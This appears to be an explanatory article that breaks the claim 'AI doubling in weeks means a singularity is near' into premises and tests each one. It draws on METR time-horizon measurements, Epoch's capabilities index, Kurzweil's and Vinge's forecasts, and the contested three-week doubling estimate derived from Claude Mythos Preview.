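# Do AI doubling times measured in weeks mean a singularity is near? How to test the claim, and Kurzweil's predictions, against current trends

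## The claim and the terms it uses

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, who expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. People now often argue that AI performance doubles every few months, or even every few weeks, so a singularity must be close, and that Kurzweil's dates confirm it.

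Leading figures in the industry talk in similar terms. Elon Musk wrote on 23 February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes both remarks.

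Others argue directly from the pace of results. In August 2026 Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, improved an old bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. In late November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the hypothesis. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) calls the three months between these results "the real headline".

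### The inference as numbered premises

The argument is easier to test in pieces:

1. AI performance doubles every few weeks or months.
2. It will go on doubling at that pace, or faster.
3. Growth of that kind leads to machines beyond human ability.
4. So a singularity is near.

The philosopher David Chalmers did the same for an older argument, to show exactly what an opponent would have to deny. His first version, in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), has two premises: AI more intelligent than any human will exist, and if it exists, AI far beyond the human level will exist too. The conclusion is that AI far beyond the human level will exist. This version doesn't include a doubling time. When Chalmers added times, he allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each stage after that. He put little trust in dates based on hardware trends because he saw software as the bottleneck.

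The doubling argument is bolder because it gives a date. Chalmers uses a separate premise to get from machines beyond human ability to a singularity. The doubling argument has no such premise, but it needs one because machines could surpass people and then improve no faster than before. The table lists each part of the argument, how it could fail, and the step that tests it.

| Part of the argument | How it could fail | Step that tests it |
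|---|---|---|
| AI performance doubles every few weeks or months | Nobody has named the quantity, or the figure comes from a bad calculation | *Find out what is doubling*; *Check how a doubling time of weeks was calculated* |
| It will go on doing so, or faster | AI may add less to AI research than the argument needs, and growth may slow | *Look for AI speeding up AI research* |
| This leads to machines beyond human ability | Test scores may rise faster than the ability to do real work | *Compare benchmark trends with real work* |
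| So a singularity follows | Steady doubling may never run away | *Test whether the growth leads to a singularity* |
| And it is near | The date may shift by years with small changes in the assumptions | *Turn a trend into a date* |

People add Kurzweil's dates as outside support for the claim, not as a premise. How much support they give depends on what he forecast, his reasons, and how his earlier forecasts turned out. The steps from *Write down what Kurzweil predicted, and why* onward cover these questions.

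### Three meanings of "singularity"

Whether a singularity is near depends a good deal on what the speaker means by "singularity". Three meanings matter here, each from a different author.

Most later writers on the singularity build on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, though he did not use the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century.

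Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, so a system that outdoes every mathematician does not meet it if people still beat it at other mental work. But his argument depends on only one of these activities, designing machines. A system that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre elsewhere might therefore start the loop without ever meeting the definition. The argument also includes no speed, so each round of redesign could take a day or a decade.

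**Vinge's limit to prediction.** Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" into wide use. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, described a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". People forecast by working out what other people will do, and they cannot do that for minds much smarter than their own. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so about four years of that period remain.

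Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so fast progress alone was not enough. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He traced the word to a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", but remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware trends would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

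**Kurzweil's merger.** In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His version differs from others because people join the machines rather than fall behind them, until no distinction remains between human and machine. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* gives his dates as about 2045 for the singularity and 2029 for a machine that can pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps 2045 and ties it to connecting human brains directly with AI. Anyone who cites him for a singularity in 2029 is confusing it with his Turing test prediction.

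Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, showed that the ideas of Kurzweil, Good and Vinge support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, extending today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's view that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts Good's view, on which progress would then leave the old trend behind. Someone who believes in a runaway explosion therefore shouldn't use a smooth curve to predict events after it starts.

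People now use the word even more loosely. According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, Musk uses it to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May 2026 that "We're at the foothills of the singularity", and told Semafor that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman in July as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that by 6 December he was saying that humanity is "on the eve of" it. If the word referred to a fixed threshold, humanity could not have passed it in July and still be approaching it in December, and Sanders notes that no agreed, measurable threshold exists.

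The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, makes the same complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, writing that as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term. He tries several definitions and finds that AI meets none of them. His conclusion is hardest to dispute for Kurzweil's definition, because people have not merged with AI through brain interfaces. Whether AI meets Good's definition depends on what it can do, which has changed a lot since Marcus wrote in the summer of 2026.

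### The mathematical meaning, and plain exponential growth

The term comes from mathematics, where a curve has a singularity at a point if its value grows without limit as it approaches that point. Kurzweil illustrates this with 1/x as x approaches zero. The same can happen over time if a quantity equals 1 divided by the number of years left before some date. It equals 1 with a year left, 2 with six months left, 4 with three months left and 8 with about six weeks left. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into that year. A curve that rises to infinity at a definite date in this way has a finite-time singularity.

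In exponential growth, by contrast, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time stays constant. Something that doubles every month doubles twelve times every year. The quantity soon becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, however short the doubling time, so even a quantity that doubles every hour has no mathematical singularity.

A singularity requires the doubling time itself to keep shrinking quickly enough. Chalmers quotes an early example from Yudkowsky, in which machines that design their own processors double their speed after two years, then after one more, then after six months, three months and so on. Those intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the process well before then.

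In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil predicts that growth rates will "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book, Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that an outside observer cannot see past, and not a point of infinity. Klainerman reads "event horizon" in the remarks of Musk and Altman as a point of no return, the moment when a system can improve itself without human help. This is a separate claim, because people might be unable to foresee the future while they could still turn back.

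Kelly's criticism applies directly to the doubling argument. He wrote on his site, The Technium, that the apparent take-off to infinity on an exponential curve will always be "just about now". The latest doubling always accounts for half of the current height, so a chart on an ordinary scale seems to shoot upward at its right-hand edge, and it would look the same ten doublings earlier or later. Altman makes a similar point in the same essay where he says we are past the event horizon, writing that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve".

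Kurzweil granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but he reasonably argued that smooth growth can still reach a level at which it matters enormously. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the same eightfold growth took the network from 10 million machines to 80 million, and that changed the world.

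But then the date comes from the level, and the steepness of the curve cannot supply it. Kurzweil's best-known parable shows this too. Lily pads double every few days on a lake, and while they cover less than 1% of it the owner goes on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and he comes home to a covered lake and dead fish. He could have worked out the day in advance, because he knew the size of the lake. Anyone who wants to do the same for AI has to say what level of performance counts as a full lake, and how far off it is now. (The pads, of course, stop spreading when they reach the shore.)

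### What a doubling time means over a year

To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, count how many doublings fit into twelve months and multiply by two that many times:

**growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles about 1.71 times a year (12 ÷ 7), so it grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year (2^1.71). If the doubling time is in weeks, the number of doublings a year is 52 divided by that time.

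| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.71 | about 3.3 times | about 11 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.33 | about 10 times | about 100 times |
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096 times | about 17 million times |
| 3 weeks | 17.33 | about 165,000 times | about 27 billion times |

The results spread so widely because the doubling time sits in the exponent. Halving it does not double the yearly growth but squares it.

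Suppose an AI system can handle tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this task length doubles at a steady rate. After a year, the system can handle tasks of a little over three hours if the length doubles every seven months, and ten hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. If it doubles every month, the length reaches 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. If it doubles every three weeks, the length reaches about 165,000 hours, or more than eighty years of full-time work.

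A claim that AI "doubles in weeks" can mean very different things. The best current estimate for software tasks, from the AI evaluator METR, is 3.6 months, or about 16 weeks. Someone who talks of weeks may be describing that trend, or may mean three weeks, which implies about 16,000 times as much growth in a year as METR's estimate does. Before arguing about what follows from the claim, it helps to ask how many weeks are meant and what is doubling. METR's estimate applies to the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, while "AI performance", the term in the first premise, could mean almost anything.

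## Find out what is doubling

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the computation used to train AI doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a figure cited in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's revenue grew at almost the same pace in 2025. In its funding announcement that September, the company reported that its annual run rate had risen from about $1 billion in January to over $5 billion by August, doubling about every three and a half months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar doubling time of 3.6 months for the time horizon of AI models. Time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

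"AI doubles every three and a half months" has been roughly true of three different things: the computation developers put into their models, one company's revenue from its models, and the length of the software tasks models could do.

Other quantities double at different rates. For training compute, a longer record gives a slower rate. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024), a study for the research group Epoch AI, covered 2010 to 2024. Computation per dollar grows more slowly still. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) compared 470 graphics chips, the kind used to train AI, and found a doubling about every two and a half years. Kurzweil's dates rest on computation per dollar, so anyone who supports them with METR's doubling time is using a measure of a different quantity.

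| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times a year, 2010–2024 | 5 to 6 months | How much computation developers put into a model |
| Computation per dollar | about 1.3 times a year, 2006–2021 | about 2.5 years | How cheap that computation is |
| Revenue (Anthropic) | about fivefold, January–August 2025 | about 3.5 months | What customers will pay |
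| Time horizon | about 10 times a year, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | How long a software task models can do |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | about 14 points a year since September 2024 | none | How far models have come across many benchmarks |

A developer can double its training compute by buying twice as many chips, and its revenue by finding new customers for a model it already has. Neither requires a more capable model. Only the last two rows measure what AI can do, and only one of them has a doubling time.

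### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The first version had 170: 97 from a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, seven research engineering problems of about eight hours each, and 66 single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool with custom code for a graphics chip takes eight hours. A program scores every answer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks.

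METR next times people on the same tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

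METR uses estimates for many of the long tasks, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. The January version has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and only five of them have measured human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole collection rely on an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. When METR (2026) checked such estimates against tasks that people had also completed, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could actually take two hours or 32.

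METR then runs each model on each task several times, usually six to eight, and records each run as a pass or a fail. Human reviewers check runs that look like cheating. The time the model takes does not affect the result.

The passes and fails give a scatter of success rates, high for short tasks and low for long ones, and METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. Its formula comes down to this:

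**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are numbers that METR estimates for each model. METR picks the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *β* sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

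Take a made-up model with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1:

| Human time for the task | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Real curves tend to be shallower, so their two horizons are further apart. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR's fit gave 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. A horizon quoted without its success rate can therefore be misread by a factor of ten.

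Finally, METR plots the 50% horizons of frontier models, those that led the field when they came out, against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same height and exponential growth appears as a straight line. The doubling time is the number of days the line takes to rise by that height.

### The published doubling times

METR has published several doubling times, and they differ by more than a factor of two. The table also includes two single-year figures from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

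| Source | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | – | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 only | 185 days | – | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days | – | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
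| METR, January 2026, old tasks | since 2024 | 109 days | – | 10 times |
| METR, January 2026, new tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | – | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026, new tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026, new tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | – | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | up to November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – | 10 times |

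The starting date matters a great deal. On the same new tasks, the January figure is 196 days, 131 days or 89 days depending on whether the line starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. (The 196-day line borrows the old estimates for the earliest models, which METR did not test again.)

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models had not improved. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

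Doubling times estimated from different periods and tasks can't safely be compared to tell whether progress is speeding up. The estimate fell from seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026, which suggests that the doubling time halved in under two years. But January's estimate was 89 days, and 3.6 months is about 110 days, which suggests that progress has slowed since January. A rough check from the endpoints gives one doubling every 4.2 months. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months.

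Together, the figures suggest a doubling time of roughly three to four months since 2024, compared with about seven months in the longer record. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January release, described this as a change from about threefold growth a year to about tenfold. It also predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, took up a sizable share of compute spending. That slowdown had not happened by November 2026. Even so, the shortest doubling time in the table is nearly 13 weeks.

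### The trend is firmer than the horizons

The horizon of any single model is far less certain than the chart suggests. In January METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The collection had few very long tasks, and when a model passes most of them, there is little evidence of where its limit lies. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update added longer tasks.

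Fitting the curve also produces odd results. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR (2026) changed all of those failures into passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve dropped more steeply without the early failures and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the model's 50% horizon to just over seven hours.

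The doubling time is much more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. An error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the whole line shifts upward without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks along the line can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. Their faster times would make the hard tasks, and therefore the recent horizons, look shorter than they are.

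### Why the Epoch index has no doubling time

Epoch AI's index starts from a similar idea. A statistical model uses AIs' scores on many benchmarks to estimate each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. Unlike METR, Epoch does not tie the result to an outside measure such as human time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

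In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch also scores models by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software, so which model is ahead depends on which score is used. Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the overall record to 174 by 11 November, according to that day's Epoch newsletter. An Epoch data insight from September 2026 found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

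Nobody can turn those 14 points into a doubling time, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On that scale, a rise from 160 to 174 is an increase of 9%. If Epoch had chosen 230 and 250, the same progress would be a rise from 260 to 274, or 5%. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Minutes of human work have a real zero, so it makes sense to say that a time horizon has doubled.

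Yet the two scales can describe the same progress. In a year, the index rises 14 points while METR's horizon doubles 3.33 times, a tenfold increase. Each doubling therefore corresponds to about 4.2 index points, so the same progress appears as a straight line on the index chart and an exponential curve on the horizon chart.

Nguyen and Fithian found this in METR's own data. Their statistical model gives each AI an ability score, which plays much the same role as an ECI score. After they rescaled these scores, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart with its logarithmic axis. Roughly, the horizon in hours is an exponential function of the ability score, so it doubles at regular intervals when the score rises steadily.

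That also makes it risky to convert points into hours. At 4.2 points per doubling, a model that Epoch scored four points too high would appear to have nearly twice its true horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares one such conversion with figures from inside OpenAI. The conversion puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so the index would have to be off by around 30 points, or two years of progress, to account for it. Most of the gap must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is the difference between benchmark tasks and real work, which is the subject of *Compare benchmark trends with real work*.

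### Does human task time build the exponential in?

A sceptic can use all this to argue that METR's exponential comes from its choice of unit. METR's formula assumes that equal ratios between task lengths are equal steps for an AI, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. If ability then improves by equal steps, the hours must grow exponentially.

The formula contains no dates. METR fits each model's curve separately, from passes and fails alone, and adds release dates only when it draws the chart. Nguyen and Fithian call the growth "entirely empirical" and do not challenge it. If ability had risen quickly and then levelled off, the same method would have shown horizons levelling off too. METR also tried other curves on the models released between 2019 and March 2025. A straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which has a finite-time singularity, both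 fitted much worse than an exponential.

So the horizons have grown exponentially. But the objection is right that hours are a choice of unit, and the reply doesn't show that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. METR's formula assumes that it is, and Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis.

They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a person, fitting one flexible curve shared by all the AIs. Over most of the range, difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time, much as METR assumed. Between about two and 30 minutes, however, the curve is nearly flat, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the AIs than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though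 both are tenfold increases and cover the same height on METR's chart.

To check that the new curve was a real improvement, they set aside groups of tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the tasks they had set aside. The models with the new curve had the better average score on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's original intervals.

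This affects the doubling times in the table. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes was inside the flat stretch, so any trend that starts with it in 2023 includes some doublings that required little gain in ability. The models of 2025 and 2026 are well past 30 minutes, where each doubling seems to reflect about the same gain. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond the 30 hours or so that the old tasks covered, and their data stop in May 2026, before METR's longer tasks. Horizons could then grow quickly with little change in ability if the curve is flat, or barely grow despite steady progress if it is steep.

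### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon on METR's chart measures how difficult tasks are, in hours of human work. People often misread the chart because its measures are complex, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The most common mistake is to take the horizon for the time a model can work unattended, a reading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, and a model can also run for a whole day on something simple. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task in METR's sense, because a thousand people could each take one.

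The human hours also depend on who does the task. METR's testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tried some real jobs from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take someone who knows the project seven to 24 minutes.

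A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of solving a particular task of that length can be far from even. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the AIs. In 83% of cases, every run of an AI on a task had the same outcome, while the simple formula would predict about 60%. An AI that fails a task will therefore often fail it again on a retry.

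These figures come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In the November update, models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

Doubling a system's time horizon does not mean doubling its intelligence. One paper from 2026 extrapolates to systems "5000 times more capable" than GPT-4, which makes sense as a ratio of time horizons. GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes, and 5,000 times that is 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. A system that could do two-month software projects half the time would be extremely useful. But a person who can carry out a two-month project is not 5,000 times as intelligent as one who can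 only look up a fact, and no one has a unit for making that comparison. On Epoch's scale, at the recent rate of 4.2 points per doubling, the same progress would be about 50 points.

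## Check how a doubling time of weeks was calculated

METR's shortest published doubling time is nearly 13 weeks, so a figure of three or seven weeks must come from a further calculation. Usually somebody has drawn a new trend line through two recent models and perhaps converted the result from one scale to another. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Because of safety concerns, the company gave the model only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

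### How one model produced a figure of three weeks

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores don't match Epoch's public ones. In the Mythos Preview system card, the testing report released with the model, Anthropic plotted only the Claude models that set a new company record. It then fitted one straight line to the scores up to a chosen model, the breakpoint, and another to the scores after it. Dividing the second slope by the first shows how much progress sped up. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

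An essay from that spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, converted these ratios into doubling times. It took three months as the doubling time of the 50% time horizon since 2024, assumed that the horizon's growth would speed up as much as the index's had, and divided three months by each ratio.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | A three-month doubling time becomes |
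|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 1.6 months, about 7 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 0.7 months, about 3 weeks |

The doubling time falls by more than half when the breakpoint moves by one model. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, only one model comes after it, 61 days later. The slope then depends on one difference in scores and one short time interval, and both are uncertain.

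The analyst estimated the gap on Anthropic's chart at about eight points, or seven on a later version. Eight points in 61 days is about 48 points a year, which is three times the old rate and well short of 4.28 times. He noticed the mismatch and wondered whether he had misread the chart.

In June, Anthropic estimated Mythos Preview's score at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. That interval is nearly as wide as the jump from Opus 4.6, which scored about 152. Even if the Opus 4.6 score were exact, the gap could be four to 11 points, and the same arithmetic would give a doubling time of three to eight weeks.

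The date is uncertain too. Anthropic did not plan a general release, so it may have announced the model at an earlier stage than usual. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi suspected the opposite, that Anthropic had tested it after a longer delay than other models. If the same model had appeared a month later, eight points would have worked out to 32 points a year, about twice the old rate.

### How the slope became 87 hours, and then 11,000

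The analyst next converted the jump into hours. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. At one doubling every 0.7 months, the horizon would double 2.86 times in two months, which gives 12 × 2^2.86, or 87 hours.

He assumed one doubling a month for the rest of 2026, roughly the middle of his range. He counted seven months, which gave 87 × 2^7, or 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work. (Nearly nine months of the year remained, and counting them all would have given about 39,000 hours.) He stressed that he did not expect this, and called the jump "likely to be an outlier".

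So the estimate for April rests on the fastest rate in the range, and the projection after it on a slower one. This is what each rate gives when applied throughout:

| Assumed doubling time | Mythos Preview in April | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 months | 87 hours | about 530,000 hours |
| 1 month | 48 hours | about 21,000 hours |
| 1.6 months | 28 hours | about 1,300 hours |
| 3 months (no speed-up) | 19 hours | about 145 hours |

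The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of less than five in April, when nobody could tell which was right, and by a factor of more than 3,000 in December.

Other people converted the same model's scores to time horizons and got much lower estimates. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared benchmark scores with METR's horizons for 14 recent models and predicted a horizon of about 16 hours. When he fitted different curves to 19 models, his estimates ranged from under 8 hours to 27. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated around 40 hours from the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's horizons.

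### What METR measured

METR had tested an early version of the model in March and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval excludes 87 hours but includes Donahue's 16, Todd's 40, and the 19 that the old trend would have given with no speed-up.

METR could not settle the matter with its tasks because it rated only five of them at 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reports. The version Anthropic announced in April may also have been stronger than the one METR tested.

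The 80% horizon is more useful here because METR has plenty of tasks of about that length. It rose from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That is 1.4 doublings in two months, or one about every six weeks. Todd had named six hours as the result to watch for, and Donahue's main fit had predicted 2.7 hours.

This doubling time of weeks comes directly from METR's measurements, with no conversion between scales. But it still depends on where the comparison starts, as the horizons Donahue lists for earlier models show.

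| Starting model | Its 80% horizon | Days until Mythos Preview | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 70 minutes | 61 | about 6 weeks |
| Opus 4.5 | 49 minutes | 134 | 10 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 38 minutes | 243 | about 15 weeks |

Progress had been slow in the two months before the jump. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had an 80% horizon of 66 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached only 70 minutes eight weeks later. A doubling time calculated from those two models would have been nearly two years.

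### What the next models showed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and Zvi found it "almost exactly on the line" of the earlier trend. This is weak evidence that the jump was a fluke, though people often cite it as proof, because Opus 4.7 belonged to a tier below Mythos and Anthropic had too little time to build it with much help from Mythos Preview. On the same 11 evaluations, Anthropic reports scores of 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for the next Opus model, and 158.3 for Mythos Preview.

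Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, was a fairer test because it belonged to the same class. If the jump had started a faster trend, Mythos 5 should have risen still further above the old line. It scored 161.3, about as far above the line as its predecessor, and Anthropic saw no further acceleration. METR tried the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

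By September, when Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, Anthropic had concluded that the jump looked like "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". At 67.4 points a year, the index would have gained 28 points in the five months after Mythos Preview, but the published scores rose by three. Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each card, and one recalculation lowered Mythos 5's score by almost two points, so the real gain may be closer to five points.

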